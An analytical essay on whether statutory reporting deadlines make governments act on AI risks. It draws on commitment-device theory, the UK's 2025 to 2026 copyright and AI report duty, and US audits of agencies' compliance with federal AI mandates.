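# Do statutory reporting deadlines bind governments to act on AI risks?

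## How a legal deadline can bind a government

A statutory deadline is a date in a law by which some part of a government must do something. Lawmakers have long set such deadlines for pollution rules, climate targets and emergency powers, and they now set them for artificial intelligence as well. Often the law requires only a report by that date. In 2025, for example, the UK Parliament ordered ministers to publish one on copyright and AI.

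Requiring a report is attractive when a technology is new, because nobody has to agree on a remedy and the work takes only some officials' time. But a government can meet the deadline without deciding anything. The minister's legal obligation ends when the report is published, even if it concludes only that the issues are complex. Whether a deadline makes a government act therefore depends on the details of the law, starting with what it requires by that date.

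### Five provisions for one risk

Suppose a legislature fears that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The table gives five invented provisions it might write into law.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | A legal duty to publish or submit a report, usually by a set date | The minister must publish a report on AI and pathogens by 1 June 2028. |
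| Action deadline | A legal date by which a government body must do something other than report | The minister must issue rules on testing AI models for this risk by 1 June 2028. |
| Review clause | A provision requiring an evaluation of a law after a set time, while the law stays in force | The minister must evaluate the testing rules after five years. |
| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it | The minister's power to block a risky model ends on 1 June 2031 unless the legislature renews it. |
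| Automatic consequence (lawyers say "hammer") | What the law makes happen if a government body misses the date, without any further decision | If no testing rules exist by 1 June 2028, no company may release a new frontier model until they do. |

A minister can fully meet a reporting duty by publishing a report that recommends further study. The same report would not meet an action deadline, because the rules would still not exist. A review clause requires an evaluation, but the law stays in force whatever the evaluation finds. Under a sunset clause, the law expires unless legislators vote to renew it. Critics of all these provisions worry about deferral, which is the use of a report, a review or a later date in place of a decision that the government could take now.

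### Commitment devices

Defenders of legal deadlines see them as commitment devices, arrangements made now that penalize a later failure to act or make it impossible. The idea of using a penalty comes from economics. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes tactics that rest on "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Announcing that limit would not convince the seller. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

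As Schelling himself pointed out, the seller can get around this tactic by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Such a contract mostly moves the negotiation to the third party, in the hope that they will be harder to reach or less inclined to give way. This weakness is serious for a government because the legislature can release a minister from a statutory date, and ministers talk to legislators every day.

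The idea of binding oneself by making an action impossible goes back to Homer. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In the social theorist Jon Elster's definition, set out in Verbeek (2007), a person commits herself by acting at one time to remove some of her later options without adding any. By this definition, a reporting duty is a weak commitment. It removes one lawful option, silence, and leaves the minister free to regulate, legislate or wait.

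People sometimes limit their own options to keep themselves from putting off unpleasant tasks, a temptation that Elster's book *Ulysses Unbound* illustrates with the old prayer for chastity and continence, "but not yet". They also do it to influence other people. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, separates strategic from non-strategic precommitment. Schelling's buyer precommits strategically, to influence the seller, while a smoker who throws away the cigarettes is guarding only against his own later choices. A legislature that sets a date for AI rules may be doing both, telling companies that rules are coming and protecting itself against its own habit of delay.

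The analogy between a person and a state is shaky, though, and Elster came to doubt it. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credited a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his views on constitutions. Seip held that people in politics "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thought this too stark, but nearer the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He added that Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, since he put wax in his rowers' ears.

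### Binding ministers and binding successors

Seip's remark fits the most common kind of statutory date, in which a legislature binds the executive. Such a constraint can work well. Schelling observed that American negotiators hold a firmer position when a law fixes their terms and everyone can see that Congress will not reconvene in time to change it. The constraint is usually weaker in Britain, where the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so ministers who dislike a date can often get Parliament to move it.

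A legislature has a harder time binding its own successors. In the UK it cannot do so, because no Parliament can pass laws that future Parliaments cannot change (UK Parliament, *Parliament's authority*). It can only make a law politically harder to repeal. Young (2023), in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty*, shows that the courts will not treat certain fundamental rights as removed by implication, so a Parliament that wants to remove one must use clear words. In Lord Hoffmann's phrase, it must "squarely confront what it is doing and accept the political cost". Young calls this an "entrenchment effect", which makes principles harder to overturn without making it illegal to do so. A duty to report on AI is not a fundamental right and would get no special treatment from judges. Still, ministers who want to remove one have to ask Parliament openly, and some would rather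 publish a thin report.

American law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. An Ohio statute had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, and in 1879 the Supreme Court held that a later legislature could move it anyway. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that courts and scholars should discard the rule behind that decision, but theirs is a minority view. They also identify a weaker device that the rule allows, which is to give a decision to a body outside Congress. Congress did this with military base closures because members agreed that some bases had to close, but each expected to give in to local voters when a particular base came up. A later majority could still repeal the scheme, but the delegation made repeal harder.

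People who benefit from a law can make it much harder politically for a government to abandon. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) gives the example of Social Security, the US public pension programme. No legal barrier protects it, but it created millions of defenders. The paper also describes a hypothetical coalition that wants climate rules to survive the next election, so it sets up a market in emission permits to give permit holders a stake in the rules. A bare duty to publish a report on AI gives nobody a comparable stake, except perhaps the officials who write it.

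### Where a date gets its force

A deadline binds a minister only if ignoring it has consequences, and the courts are the obvious way to impose them. In the US, a federal statute lets people sue when an agency misses a deadline, and a judge can order the agency to act. This works best when the duty is clear. A judge can easily see that no report exists, but will have far more trouble deciding whether a forty-page document with no substance counts as one. The judge also doesn't choose the policy that should follow. A ruling can put pressure on a government even when it doesn't change the law. British courts can declare an Act incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down, and Young cites Lord Reed, the president of the Supreme Court, for the view that Parliament will want to avoid the harsh criticism that follows. A late report would surely cause less embarrassment.

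A legislature can also give a deadline force by holding back part of a department's budget until the report arrives. This arrangement resembles Schelling's bet and has the same weakness, because the legislature loses nothing by releasing the money early as a favour.

Publicity is the easiest way to make a deadline bind a government. Schelling called the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment, and sometimes the only one, but he said that both the original position and the final outcome have to be known. A report sent privately to a committee doesn't meet that condition, and neither does a public duty with a vague date such as "in due course".

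A legislature can also appoint an independent reviewer, a body outside the government department, to write or check the report. Schelling also noted that an insurance company can threaten to sue more credibly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. Similarly, a reviewer who needs to be believed next year has a reason to be candid this year. A candid report does not oblige the government to respond, so some laws add a reply duty, which requires the government to answer the report publicly by a set date.

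If missing a deadline has an automatic legal consequence, the law changes on that day without anyone having to notice the delay, sue or embarrass the government. The effect depends largely on whom the change hurts. If companies cannot release new models until testing rules exist, they will press the ministry to write the rules. They will also press the legislature to lift the ban, which would remove the consequence.

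A legal deadline can also bind a government through the loss of a power. Ordinary statutes last until someone repeals them, but a law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* recounts Thomas Jefferson's claim that every law naturally expires after 19 years, and James Madison's reply that making law too mutable would invite disorder. A sunset clause pushes a government to act only when the government wants to keep what would expire. Ministers will ask the legislature to renew a surveillance power, but they will happily let a burdensome duty lapse.

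### Patrols and alarms

Courts and publicity both depend on somebody noticing the failure and caring about it. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for legislators to detect failures, and the distinction is still central to the field. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Introduction to the American Political Process* (2020), summarise it. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators inspect agencies themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, so that these groups can do the monitoring. Legislators want re-election, so they prefer alarms, which leave the work to outsiders and produce complaints that voters care about. A Congress that seems idle may therefore be in control. Bawn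 (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, adds that on this view the prospect of an alarm is enough to deter some misbehaviour. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) agrees that legislators prefer alarms, because routine monitoring is politically unrewarding while alarms attract headlines.

A reporting duty looks like police-patrol oversight, because the legislature has ordered a document for its own inspection. If McCubbins and Schwartz are right about incentives, few legislators will read it. Campaigners, journalists and companies are more likely to read it, and its main use is to help them raise the alarm.

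Bawn objects that the groups that raise alarms about an agency are, by definition, affected by its decisions, so their reports are not necessarily credible. She describes regulation as typically setting an organised interest, with the expertise to understand a proposal, against an unorganised one that must spend effort to find out. AI developers plainly belong to the first group, and the possible victims of an engineered pathogen, who do not know who they are, belong to the second. A public report with decent evidence would narrow that gap. Even a loud alarm does not determine how legislators will respond, and Hall and Miler (2008) remark that scholars know far less about individual legislators' decisions to step in than about the procedures that prompt them. Feinstein is more optimistic in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finding that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies,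 though he considers Congress poorly designed to provide them.

### Attention or delay

Officials have more tasks than time, and a legal deadline gives one task priority. Writing the report forces a department to collect evidence it might otherwise never have sought, and to put its name to conclusions that opponents can quote. A known date also helps campaigners who cannot keep a subject in the news for two years, because they can prepare for the week the report is due. When nobody yet knows how large a risk is, spending a year measuring it may well be better than writing a rule without that knowledge.

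The argument against reporting deadlines is that they can help a government put off action. Suppose some legislators want an immediate ban or a licensing scheme, and the government offers a report in eighteen months instead. If they accept, both sides can claim success. If legislators seek credit, as McCubbins and Schwartz assume, they get most of it when the law passes and have little reason to read the report. Until the report appears, the government can tell anyone who raises the subject that it is coming. By then the scandal has faded and the minister may have moved on. Posner and Vermeule count it as an advantage of binding laws that they let politicians take contentious issues off the agenda, and a reporting duty does this while requiring very little of the government. Delay does more harm in AI than in most fields, because the models under study may be out of use before the report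 appears.

Both accounts can be true of the same law, depending on whether the government lacked evidence or the will to act. A deadline can produce missing evidence, but a government that lacks the will gains only time, and a longer report will not help. An outsider often cannot tell which was lacking, because a minister asking for an extension gives the same reasons either way. Pelc (2026) describes this difficulty from the crew's side in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book. The shipmates don't know which Ulysses to trust, because the one begging for release might have learned something since he ordered them to tie him up.

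### Three tests of binding

Anyone can check whether the government met the duty on time if the law names a date and the government publishes the result.

A report meets the duty in substance if it answers the questions in the law, with evidence and with options that a minister could adopt. Judgements will differ on borderline cases, but a report that announces a further report clearly fails this test.

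The remaining test is whether action followed that would not have happened anyway. This is by far the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe what the same government would have done without the duty. Suppose the invented minister reports on AI and pathogens in June 2028 and announces testing rules in July. The report may have forced the ministry to act, or the ministry may have settled on the rules a year earlier and waited for a convenient occasion to announce them. Observers can also underestimate the duty's effect. If officials fixed a problem early because they dreaded having to describe it in public, the report will contain little of interest and the duty will look useless, although it worked.

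Some evidence can help show whether a deadline caused a government to act, such as what ministers had promised before the law passed, or how they handled a similar risk that had no deadline. Comparing large numbers of duties with and without deadlines also helps, but only to a degree, because legislatures do not set deadlines at random. They set them on subjects already under pressure, where action was likely anyway, and on subjects where legislators are deadlocked and action was unlikely.

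## The UK report on copyright and AI, 2025 to 2026

AI developers train their models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them under copyright. In the UK a developer usually needs the owner's permission to copy a work for training, but owners can seldom find out whether anyone has copied theirs. In December 2024 the government consulted on four options. It could leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, let developers copy works without permission for data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material), or let them do so unless the owner had opted out. Ministers preferred the opt-out, but dropped it fifteen months later in the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

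Parliament had required the report by law. Ministers had offered the House of Lords this duty, which required very little beyond the report itself, in place of a deadline for action.

### From a disclosure rule to a report

While the consultation was open, Parliament was considering the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which covered subjects such as digital identity checks and a register of underground pipes and cables but did not mention AI or copyright. Copyright owners cannot sue over copying they do not know about, so Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the Lords, tried to add a rule to the bill that would make AI companies tell owners which of their works the companies had used and how they had obtained them.

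When the unelected House of Lords adds something to a bill, the elected House of Commons can remove it and send the bill back. Members call this ping-pong. Peers first defeated the government over Kidron's proposals on 28 January 2025, by 145 votes to 126, according to UK Parliament. Four more rounds followed in May and June. The counts in the table come from UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) and two vote-tracking sites, Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) and TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025).

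| What the Lords asked for | Lords vote | Commons vote | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations on transparency about the data behind AI models | 12 May, 272–125 | 14 May, rejected 297–168 | UK Parliament, Beyond the Vote |
| Draft regulations on copyright transparency within six months of a government report | 19 May, 289–118 | 22 May, rejected 195–124 | UK Parliament, Beyond the Vote |
| A ministerial statement and a draft transparency bill within three months of the report | 2 June, 242–116 | 3 June, rejected 317–185 | UK Parliament, Beyond the Vote |
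| The same again | 4 June, 221–116 | 10 June, replaced with a wider reporting duty, 303–189 | UK Parliament, TheyWorkForYou |

Over successive rounds of amendments, peers reduced their demand from binding regulations to a draft bill, which Parliament would have been free to ignore. The government had already offered to write a report within 12 months, and Kidron's later amendments would have made its publication trigger a deadline for further action.

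The Commons gave cost as its formal reason for the first refusal in May, objecting to "charges on public funds" (UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). Ministers' real objection was to legislating on only one part of the problem. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, made this case in a debate on 22 May, which Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) reprints from Hansard, the official record. He argued that a rule-making power would leave too much to whoever held his office, and that successors might use it quite differently. He wanted a comprehensive law made after hearing from both industries, and said he would propose one "as soon as I can". He also said he regretted naming a preferred option, and accepted that the opt-out would not bring the two sides together.

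On 10 June the Conservative MP Julian Smith asked for a timetable and a bill to put the promise into law. "The right hon. Gentleman knows that I am not going to do that," replied Chris Bryant, the minister in charge, according to Westminster Brief. Bryant called transparency one piece of a jigsaw, alongside licensing and technical tools. He cited the Digital Economy Act 2010 as a law that had gone through a proper process, with a white paper first, but said the next government never implemented most of it.

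Bryant did offer to have ministers publish the report in nine months instead of 12, extend it to cover enforcement and models from overseas, and give Parliament a progress statement after six months. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons culture committee, called the offer a "thinly veiled attempt to kick the can down the road". She said ministers were giving themselves nine months to conclude what everybody already knew, that the opt-out was unworkable.

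The Lords gave way the next day. In the debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Commons Amendments* (2025), Baroness Jones, the minister, said that the government's plans would give copyright holders as much protection as possible through transparency, enforcement and payment, and that its report "will contain our proposals to put this in place". Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, asked why ministers would not at least take a power that they could choose to use later. Jones answered that ministers already had sufficient powers to make the regulations they might want. Her answer is in tension with Kyle's argument that only a comprehensive new law would do. If Jones was right, ministers could have regulated straight after the report.

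Other pressures probably did more than the reporting duty to win the Lords' consent. Kidron had told peers on 4 June that she would accept whatever the Commons decided. The Conservative front bench disliked prolonged standoffs with the elected chamber, and Bryant had warned that delay could endanger the EU's decision to let personal data flow freely to Britain. The government's chief whip complained that peers had spent nine and a half hours on the last four rounds. Kidron dismissed the final offer as "more process and nonsense". Lord Berkeley, a composer, had tabled one last amendment requiring disclosure, but withdrew it without a vote.

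### What sections 135 to 137 required

The Act became law on 19 June 2025. Section 135 required the technology secretary to publish an economic impact assessment of each of the four options. Section 137 required a statement within six months on progress towards publishing the documents, but not on progress towards a policy.

The main duty was in section 136, which appears in the statute under the heading *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*. The report had to consider the four options and any alternatives the minister thought appropriate. It also had to "consider, and make proposals in relation to" five themes:

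- technical measures for controlling the use of copyright works;
- the effect of copyright on developers' access to data;
- disclosure by developers of what they use and how they get it;
- licensing;
- enforcement, including by a regulator.

The report had to include proposals about AI systems from outside the UK under each theme, and ministers had to consider the likely effects on small businesses and individuals as well as large firms.

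The word "proposals" makes this duty stronger than many, because a survey of opinion alone would not satisfy it. But the Act did not require anyone to carry out the proposals, and it set no automatic consequence for a late report. It also did not appoint an independent reviewer, so the department whose plan was in dispute assessed that plan itself. Even the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that normally checks the government's impact assessments, had no statutory role at this stage.

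### What ministers published

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its progress statement, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 15 December 2025, three days before the deadline. About eighty officials had read the consultation responses, without using AI. Of the people who answered the online survey, 88% wanted licences in every case and 3% backed the government's opt-out. Those figures do not measure public opinion, because most responses came from the creative industries and more than 3,000 followed templates that campaigners had circulated. Most technology companies favoured one of the two exceptions.

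Kyle had announced expert working groups on 22 May, but according to the same statement they first met between 24 November and 4 December, less than four months before the deadline.

Ministers published both the report and the economic assessment on 18 March 2026, the last day of the nine-month period. They had received 11,520 responses. They wrote that they would not change copyright law until they were confident that a reform would meet their objectives for the economy and for citizens. The table shows what they proposed on each subject, including three that the Act did not require them to cover.

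| Subject | In the Act's list? | What ministers proposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright and access to training data | Yes | Drop the opt-out as the preferred option and gather evidence on alternatives | A decision to withdraw, with further work on a replacement |
| Disclosure of training data | Yes | Watch other countries' rules and develop best practice with industry | Further work |
| Technical tools for controlling use | Yes | Support market-led standards and keep the need for regulation under review | Further work |
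| Licensing | Yes | Leave the market alone "at this stage" and monitor it | A decision not to act for now |
| Enforcement | Yes | Look for barriers, and consider a regulator's role if disclosure laws arrive | Further work |
| Labels on AI content | No | Explore best practice with industry | Further work |
| Works that a computer makes without a human author | No | Remove their copyright protection | A decision in favour of changing the law |
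| Digital replicas of a person's voice or face | No | Explore options, perhaps including a new legal right | Further work |

The only clear proposal to change the law concerned computer-generated works, which British law has protected since 1988. This was a side question in the consultation, and peers had not fought over it. The Act explicitly required proposals on overseas AI systems, but ministers proposed to keep monitoring developments and court rulings abroad.

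### On time, but thin

The government met both statutory deadlines, one of them on the last day, although the duty carried no penalty for missing them.

It is harder to judge whether the report met the duty in substance. Read literally, the Act required only proposals, and "we propose to continue monitoring" is one, so a court would probably accept it. But Jones had told peers to expect proposals for putting protection in place, and the report contains none on disclosure. Most respondents wanted developers to reveal their sources. Ministers agreed that greater transparency would help owners assert their rights, but they offered best practice, which developers can decline to follow. The report is easier to defend on licensing, where leaving the market alone was a real choice that many respondents supported, including some from the creative industries.

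The economic assessment, UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is weaker still. It contains no monetary estimate of the costs or benefits of any option, and it names no preferred option. In April 2026 a member of the Lords asked whether such a document fully met the requirements of section 135. Baroness Lloyd, for the government, replied that the section required an assessment of each of the four options and that the document provided these, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. She was right about the text, and peers who wanted monetary estimates should have made the section require them.

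### Deferral, or pressure that worked

Before the duty became law, Dinenage had accused ministers of putting off a decision, and the timing of events supports her accusation. Kyle had conceded the main point about the opt-out in May 2025, so the most important decision in the report had effectively been made ten months earlier. Ministers justified further delay by citing a lack of evidence, but research they had commissioned into licensing and AI adoption had not produced results by the deadline. If the department had wanted the evidence by March 2026, it would have started its working groups in July 2025.

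Ministers had a better argument than their critics allowed, because some of the uncertainty was outside their control. American courts were still deciding whether training on copyright works is lawful there, and the EU was reviewing its own disclosure rules. Most developers train their largest models abroad, so a British rule on training might affect few of them. Piracy Monitor's *UK Parliament de-recommends copyright protection exception for AI, policy work ongoing* quotes a statement in which Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, claimed a Lords committee's support for taking time. But none of this really explains why ministers didn't propose a disclosure rule, which would have produced some of the missing evidence by making companies say what they had copied.

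Defenders of the duty can say that it forced ministers to set out the options in public, though without full cost estimates, and helped to end a plan that almost nobody liked. Officials also acknowledged that they knew of no frontier model trained in UK data centres, which undercuts the idea that existing law was protecting a British training industry. They thought that requiring licences even for imported models might lead some overseas developers to delay their products or leave the UK market, and they doubted that an opt-out would have much legal effect on developers who trained elsewhere. Both sides of the dispute can now cite the government on these points, which neither could do before March 2026.

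The consultation closed in February 2025 with its lopsided result. More than 400 well-known creators, including Paul McCartney and Elton John, wrote to the prime minister to protest. Kyle made his admission on 22 May, four weeks before the Act became law, and on 10 June a Labour MP referred in passing to Kyle's clarification that the government no longer had a preferred position. The campaign and the consultation therefore deserve most of the credit for ending the opt-out. The duty mainly set the date by which ministers had to put the decision in writing. Governments usually answer their own consultations eventually, but nothing else would have made this one answer by 18 March 2026.

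The dispute over the reporting duty probably achieved more than the duty itself. Kyle spoke on 22 May because the Lords had again sent the bill back with a demand for regulations, and an MP suggested to him during the debate that he might not otherwise have come to the House. He made a concession under the threat of a deadline for action, before any report existed.

### What followed

People outside government also used the deadline, as defenders of reporting dates hope they will. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its own report on 6 March, twelve days before the deadline. According to Pinsent Masons (2026), the committee asked ministers to rule out a new data-mining exception and to strengthen licensing, transparency and enforcement under existing law.

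British governments reply to such committees by convention, and the government replied to this one on 15 May. It confirmed that it no longer preferred the opt-out and had no current plans to amend copyright law, according to the law firm Berry Smith's *Report on AI, Copyright, and the Creative Industries* (2026). Another law firm, Slaughter and May, found that the reply largely repeated the government's March position. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the committee, welcomed the change of position on the opt-out but said the government now had to help the licensing market develop (Wired-GOV, *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026). By August she was appealing to a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI* (2026).

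The Lords' rejected amendments roughly indicate what an action deadline might have produced. Counting from 18 March, the version of 2 June 2025 would have required a draft transparency bill by mid-June 2026, and the version of 19 May draft regulations by mid-September. Ministers might have written weak drafts or asked Parliament for more time. Instead, they were still discussing guidance in August. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training data and gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government replied on 27 August that it would look at best practice on disclosure as part of a review of creators' control over their work, which it had announced in March.

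Separately, the picture agency Getty Images lost a copyright claim against the AI company Stability AI in the High Court in 2025 and took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons describes the case in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* and expects the appeal to leave some of the main questions open. The wider AI bill, which Jones had mentioned as another possible route, has not appeared.

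Ministers met the deadlines in the Act but missed at least one of the dates they set themselves after the report. They had planned a consultation on digital replicas for summer 2026 and an interim report from a taskforce on labelling for the autumn. On 13 October, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Dinenage asked which minister was now responsible for the subject, when the consultation would begin and whether the taskforce's report was still coming. She wrote that the government had yet to set out what regulatory action it intended to take. A change of prime minister and a reorganisation of departments in the meantime may excuse some of the delay. Once ministers had met the statutory duty, no official was legally obliged to take the subject further.

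## US laws and orders on federal use of AI, 2019 to 2025

US federal agencies have a much worse record of meeting AI deadlines than British ministers, who met both of Parliament's dates. Most of the agencies' duties, though, concerned their own use of AI, in systems such as fraud detection at the tax service and face matching at the border. Congress and two presidents told agencies to plan for AI, list where they used it and hire people who understood it. The presidents used executive orders, which are instructions to the executive branch that have the force of law until a president revokes them, while Congress used statutes, which only Congress can repeal. The orders and the main statute dealt with similar subjects in the same few years, so comparing how agencies responded gives some idea whether they are more likely to meet a deadline set by a president or by a legislature.

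### An audit of 45 requirements

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, audited three texts:

- Executive order 13859 of February 2019, on American leadership in AI, promoted research and told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI.
- Executive order 13960 of December 2020, on trustworthy AI in government, set principles for agencies' own use and required each agency to publish a yearly inventory of its AI systems.
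- The AI in Government Act, which Congress also passed in December 2020, called for guidance to agencies, a new category of federal job and a centre of expertise.

The auditors read the texts line by line and listed every requirement to act, 45 in all. In late October and November 2022 they searched agency websites, Google and the government's AI portal for evidence that someone had carried out each one. They gave agencies the benefit of the doubt, counting a document as delivered however late it came and usually recording a requirement as unclear, not as a failure, when public sources gave no answer. Their counts follow.

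| Text | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Order 13960 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All three | 45 | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |

The two orders contained 22 duties with past due dates. Agencies had verifiably carried out seven of them, some very late, and missed three. The status of the other twelve was unclear. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issued its guidance on regulating AI about 16 months after the date in the 2019 order. A White House committee was about as late with a report on cloud computing.

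The Act had only four dated duties, and agencies had met none of them. Lawrence and colleagues give these due dates:

| Duty under the Act | Who had to do it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Send Congress a plan for an AI job series, an official category for classifying federal jobs | Office of Personnel Management | May 2021 |
| Issue guidance on buying AI, preventing discrimination and promoting innovation | OMB | October 2021 |
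| Publish plans for following that guidance | Each agency | April 2022 |
| Create the job series and estimate how many AI staff each agency needs | Office of Personnel Management | July 2022 |

Two of these four failures followed from the other two. Agencies could not plan to follow guidance that OMB had not written, and the job series depended on a plan that the personnel office had not sent. The auditors could confirm only one of the Act's requirements, an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying. This is limited evidence in the Act's favour, because the centre opened in autumn 2019, over a year before the Act passed, according to *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

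### Blank plans and missing inventories

Agencies sometimes met a requirement only formally. Under the 2019 order, agencies with regulatory powers had until May 2021 to publish an AI plan listing their legal powers over AI, the information they collected from companies and any rules they were considering. By November 2022, 18 months after the deadline, 5 of the 41 agencies the auditors checked had published one. The Energy Department filled in the official template by writing "None" in every section.

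A department that regulates few private uses of AI may accurately answer "none", but the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the foreign aid agency, USAID, also reported no legal powers over AI and no planned rules. Of 41 agencies, only the Department of Health and Human Services published a plan that named any regulatory action. It identified 11 relevant statutes, 32 collections of information and four regulatory actions it intended to take on AI, such as halting trials of medical devices. The Department of Transportation, whose branches regulate aircraft and cars, published no plan.

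The inventories were due in March 2022. By November, 76% of the 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order seemed to cover had not published one. Many of them may have had no AI to report, so the auditors looked separately at 49 whose AI use an earlier academic study had documented. Twenty-three of these had no inventory.

Published inventories also had obvious gaps. Customs and Border Protection ran a public website about its system for matching travellers' faces, yet the system was missing from the inventory. The housing department said it had no relevant uses, although the earlier study had found some.

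### Too few staff, or too little interest

Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of technical staff, a lack of committed leadership and badly defined duties. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of new PhDs in machine learning went into government in 2020. The evidence on unclear duties is stronger, because the auditors ran into the problem themselves. The 2019 order applied to agencies that a White House committee would designate, but the committee published no list. The auditors asked a committee member which agencies it had chosen and got no answer, so the list of 41 agencies is their estimate. The 2020 order did not explain whether an agency that used no AI had to say so. When an agency published no inventory, outsiders therefore could not tell whether it had failed to report or had no AI uses to list.

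They also mention a less forgiving explanation, that officials put little effort into policies they don't expect to last. President Trump signed the 2020 order that December, after losing the election. The Act became law the same month, so all four of its deadlines came due under a new administration that had not asked for it.

The audit's main weakness is that it relied on public documents. An agency that did the work but kept the results private would be marked as unclear or even as having failed, so many of the 26 unclear requirements could in fact have been met. This matters much less for the AI plans and inventories, because agencies had to publish them and filing them internally would not meet that duty.

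Staff shortages do not seem to explain everything. The auditors first released their findings in December 2022. By the following summer, eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Small Business Administration, had posted an inventory or explained that they had nothing to list, which they could presumably have done in March. Embarrassment may have prompted them to act, but Congress also wrote the inventory duty into a statute the same month as the findings, and the two effects are hard to separate.

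### The guidance arrives

When GAO checked the Act again in December 2023, OMB had still not issued the guidance, so agencies still could not write the plans that depended on it. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) notes that the job series was also missing, 17 months after its due date. Agencies kept advertising AI jobs without it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 318 such listings in 2024, up from 184 in 2021.

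OMB issued its guidance to agencies, memorandum M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, about 29 months after the deadline set by Congress. A second memorandum, on buying AI, followed in September. OMB wrote M-24-10 chiefly to carry out executive order 14110, which President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023 to govern the development and use of AI. The office that had missed Congress's deadline thus produced the same kind of document within five months of a president's order, which is the clearest evidence in this episode that the obstacle was priority more than capacity. Public interest in AI had also grown enormously since the deadline, so the order was not the only cause.

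### Better compliance in 2024

Order 14110 contained more than 100 requirements, many with short deadlines. The White House said that agencies had missed no deadlines. GAO examined 13 requirements on management and hiring that were due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them. Outside researchers had more trouble confirming compliance from public sources.

Wang and colleagues, from Stanford and a federal advisory body on administrative procedure, studied duties that applied across the government. Under OMB's memorandum, every agency had until late May 2024 to appoint a chief AI officer, and until 24 September to publish either a plan for following it or a written statement that the agency used no relevant AI. They searched for these at 266 agencies and sub-agencies, read the plans and interviewed some of the new officers anonymously. They stopped collecting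 data on 20 October, less than a month after the second deadline.

All 24 large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law on financial management, had named an officer and published a plan, though five plans were a few weeks late. Of 11 other large agencies, nine had named an officer and six had published a plan or statement. Across both groups, 86% had met the publication requirement. Wang and colleagues compare this with the 12% that had published AI plans under the 2019 order.

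That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the 86% covers 35 large agencies, while the earlier 41 included tiny regulators such as the Federal Maritime Commission. According to the lists in the two papers, 19 of the 24 large agencies were among the earlier 41, and five of those 19 had published a plan by 18 months after it was due. In 2024, all 24 published a plan within a month of the deadline. The gap is still very wide, but the earlier plans concerned the regulation of other people's AI, and some agencies may have had little to write about that.

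The improvement was also smaller for other duties. In the first audit, 17 of 22 large agencies had already published an inventory or declared they had nothing to list. Large agencies can evidently comply with an AI duty when pressed, but small ones did poorly in both studies.

### Why agencies complied

Three changes between the studies might explain the improvement. Each agency now had a named officer responsible for AI, the duties were clearer, and the White House was paying attention.

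Naming an officer probably helped, but at least three of the 11 other large agencies had one and still published no plan. Of the 80 officers whom agencies had publicly identified, 71 already held another senior post, such as chief information officer. One interviewee defended this as practical because insiders know an agency's systems, but officers at larger agencies said the workload justified a dedicated post.

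The clearer duties addressed problems found in the first audit. An agency without AI now had to say so in writing, and 13 did. OMB supplied a template and told agencies to post their plans at a standard web address, so anyone could check for them. Some confusion remained, because OMB did not specify whether a branch of a department needed its own plan, and 173 smaller agencies or bureaus relied on their parent organisation's plan.

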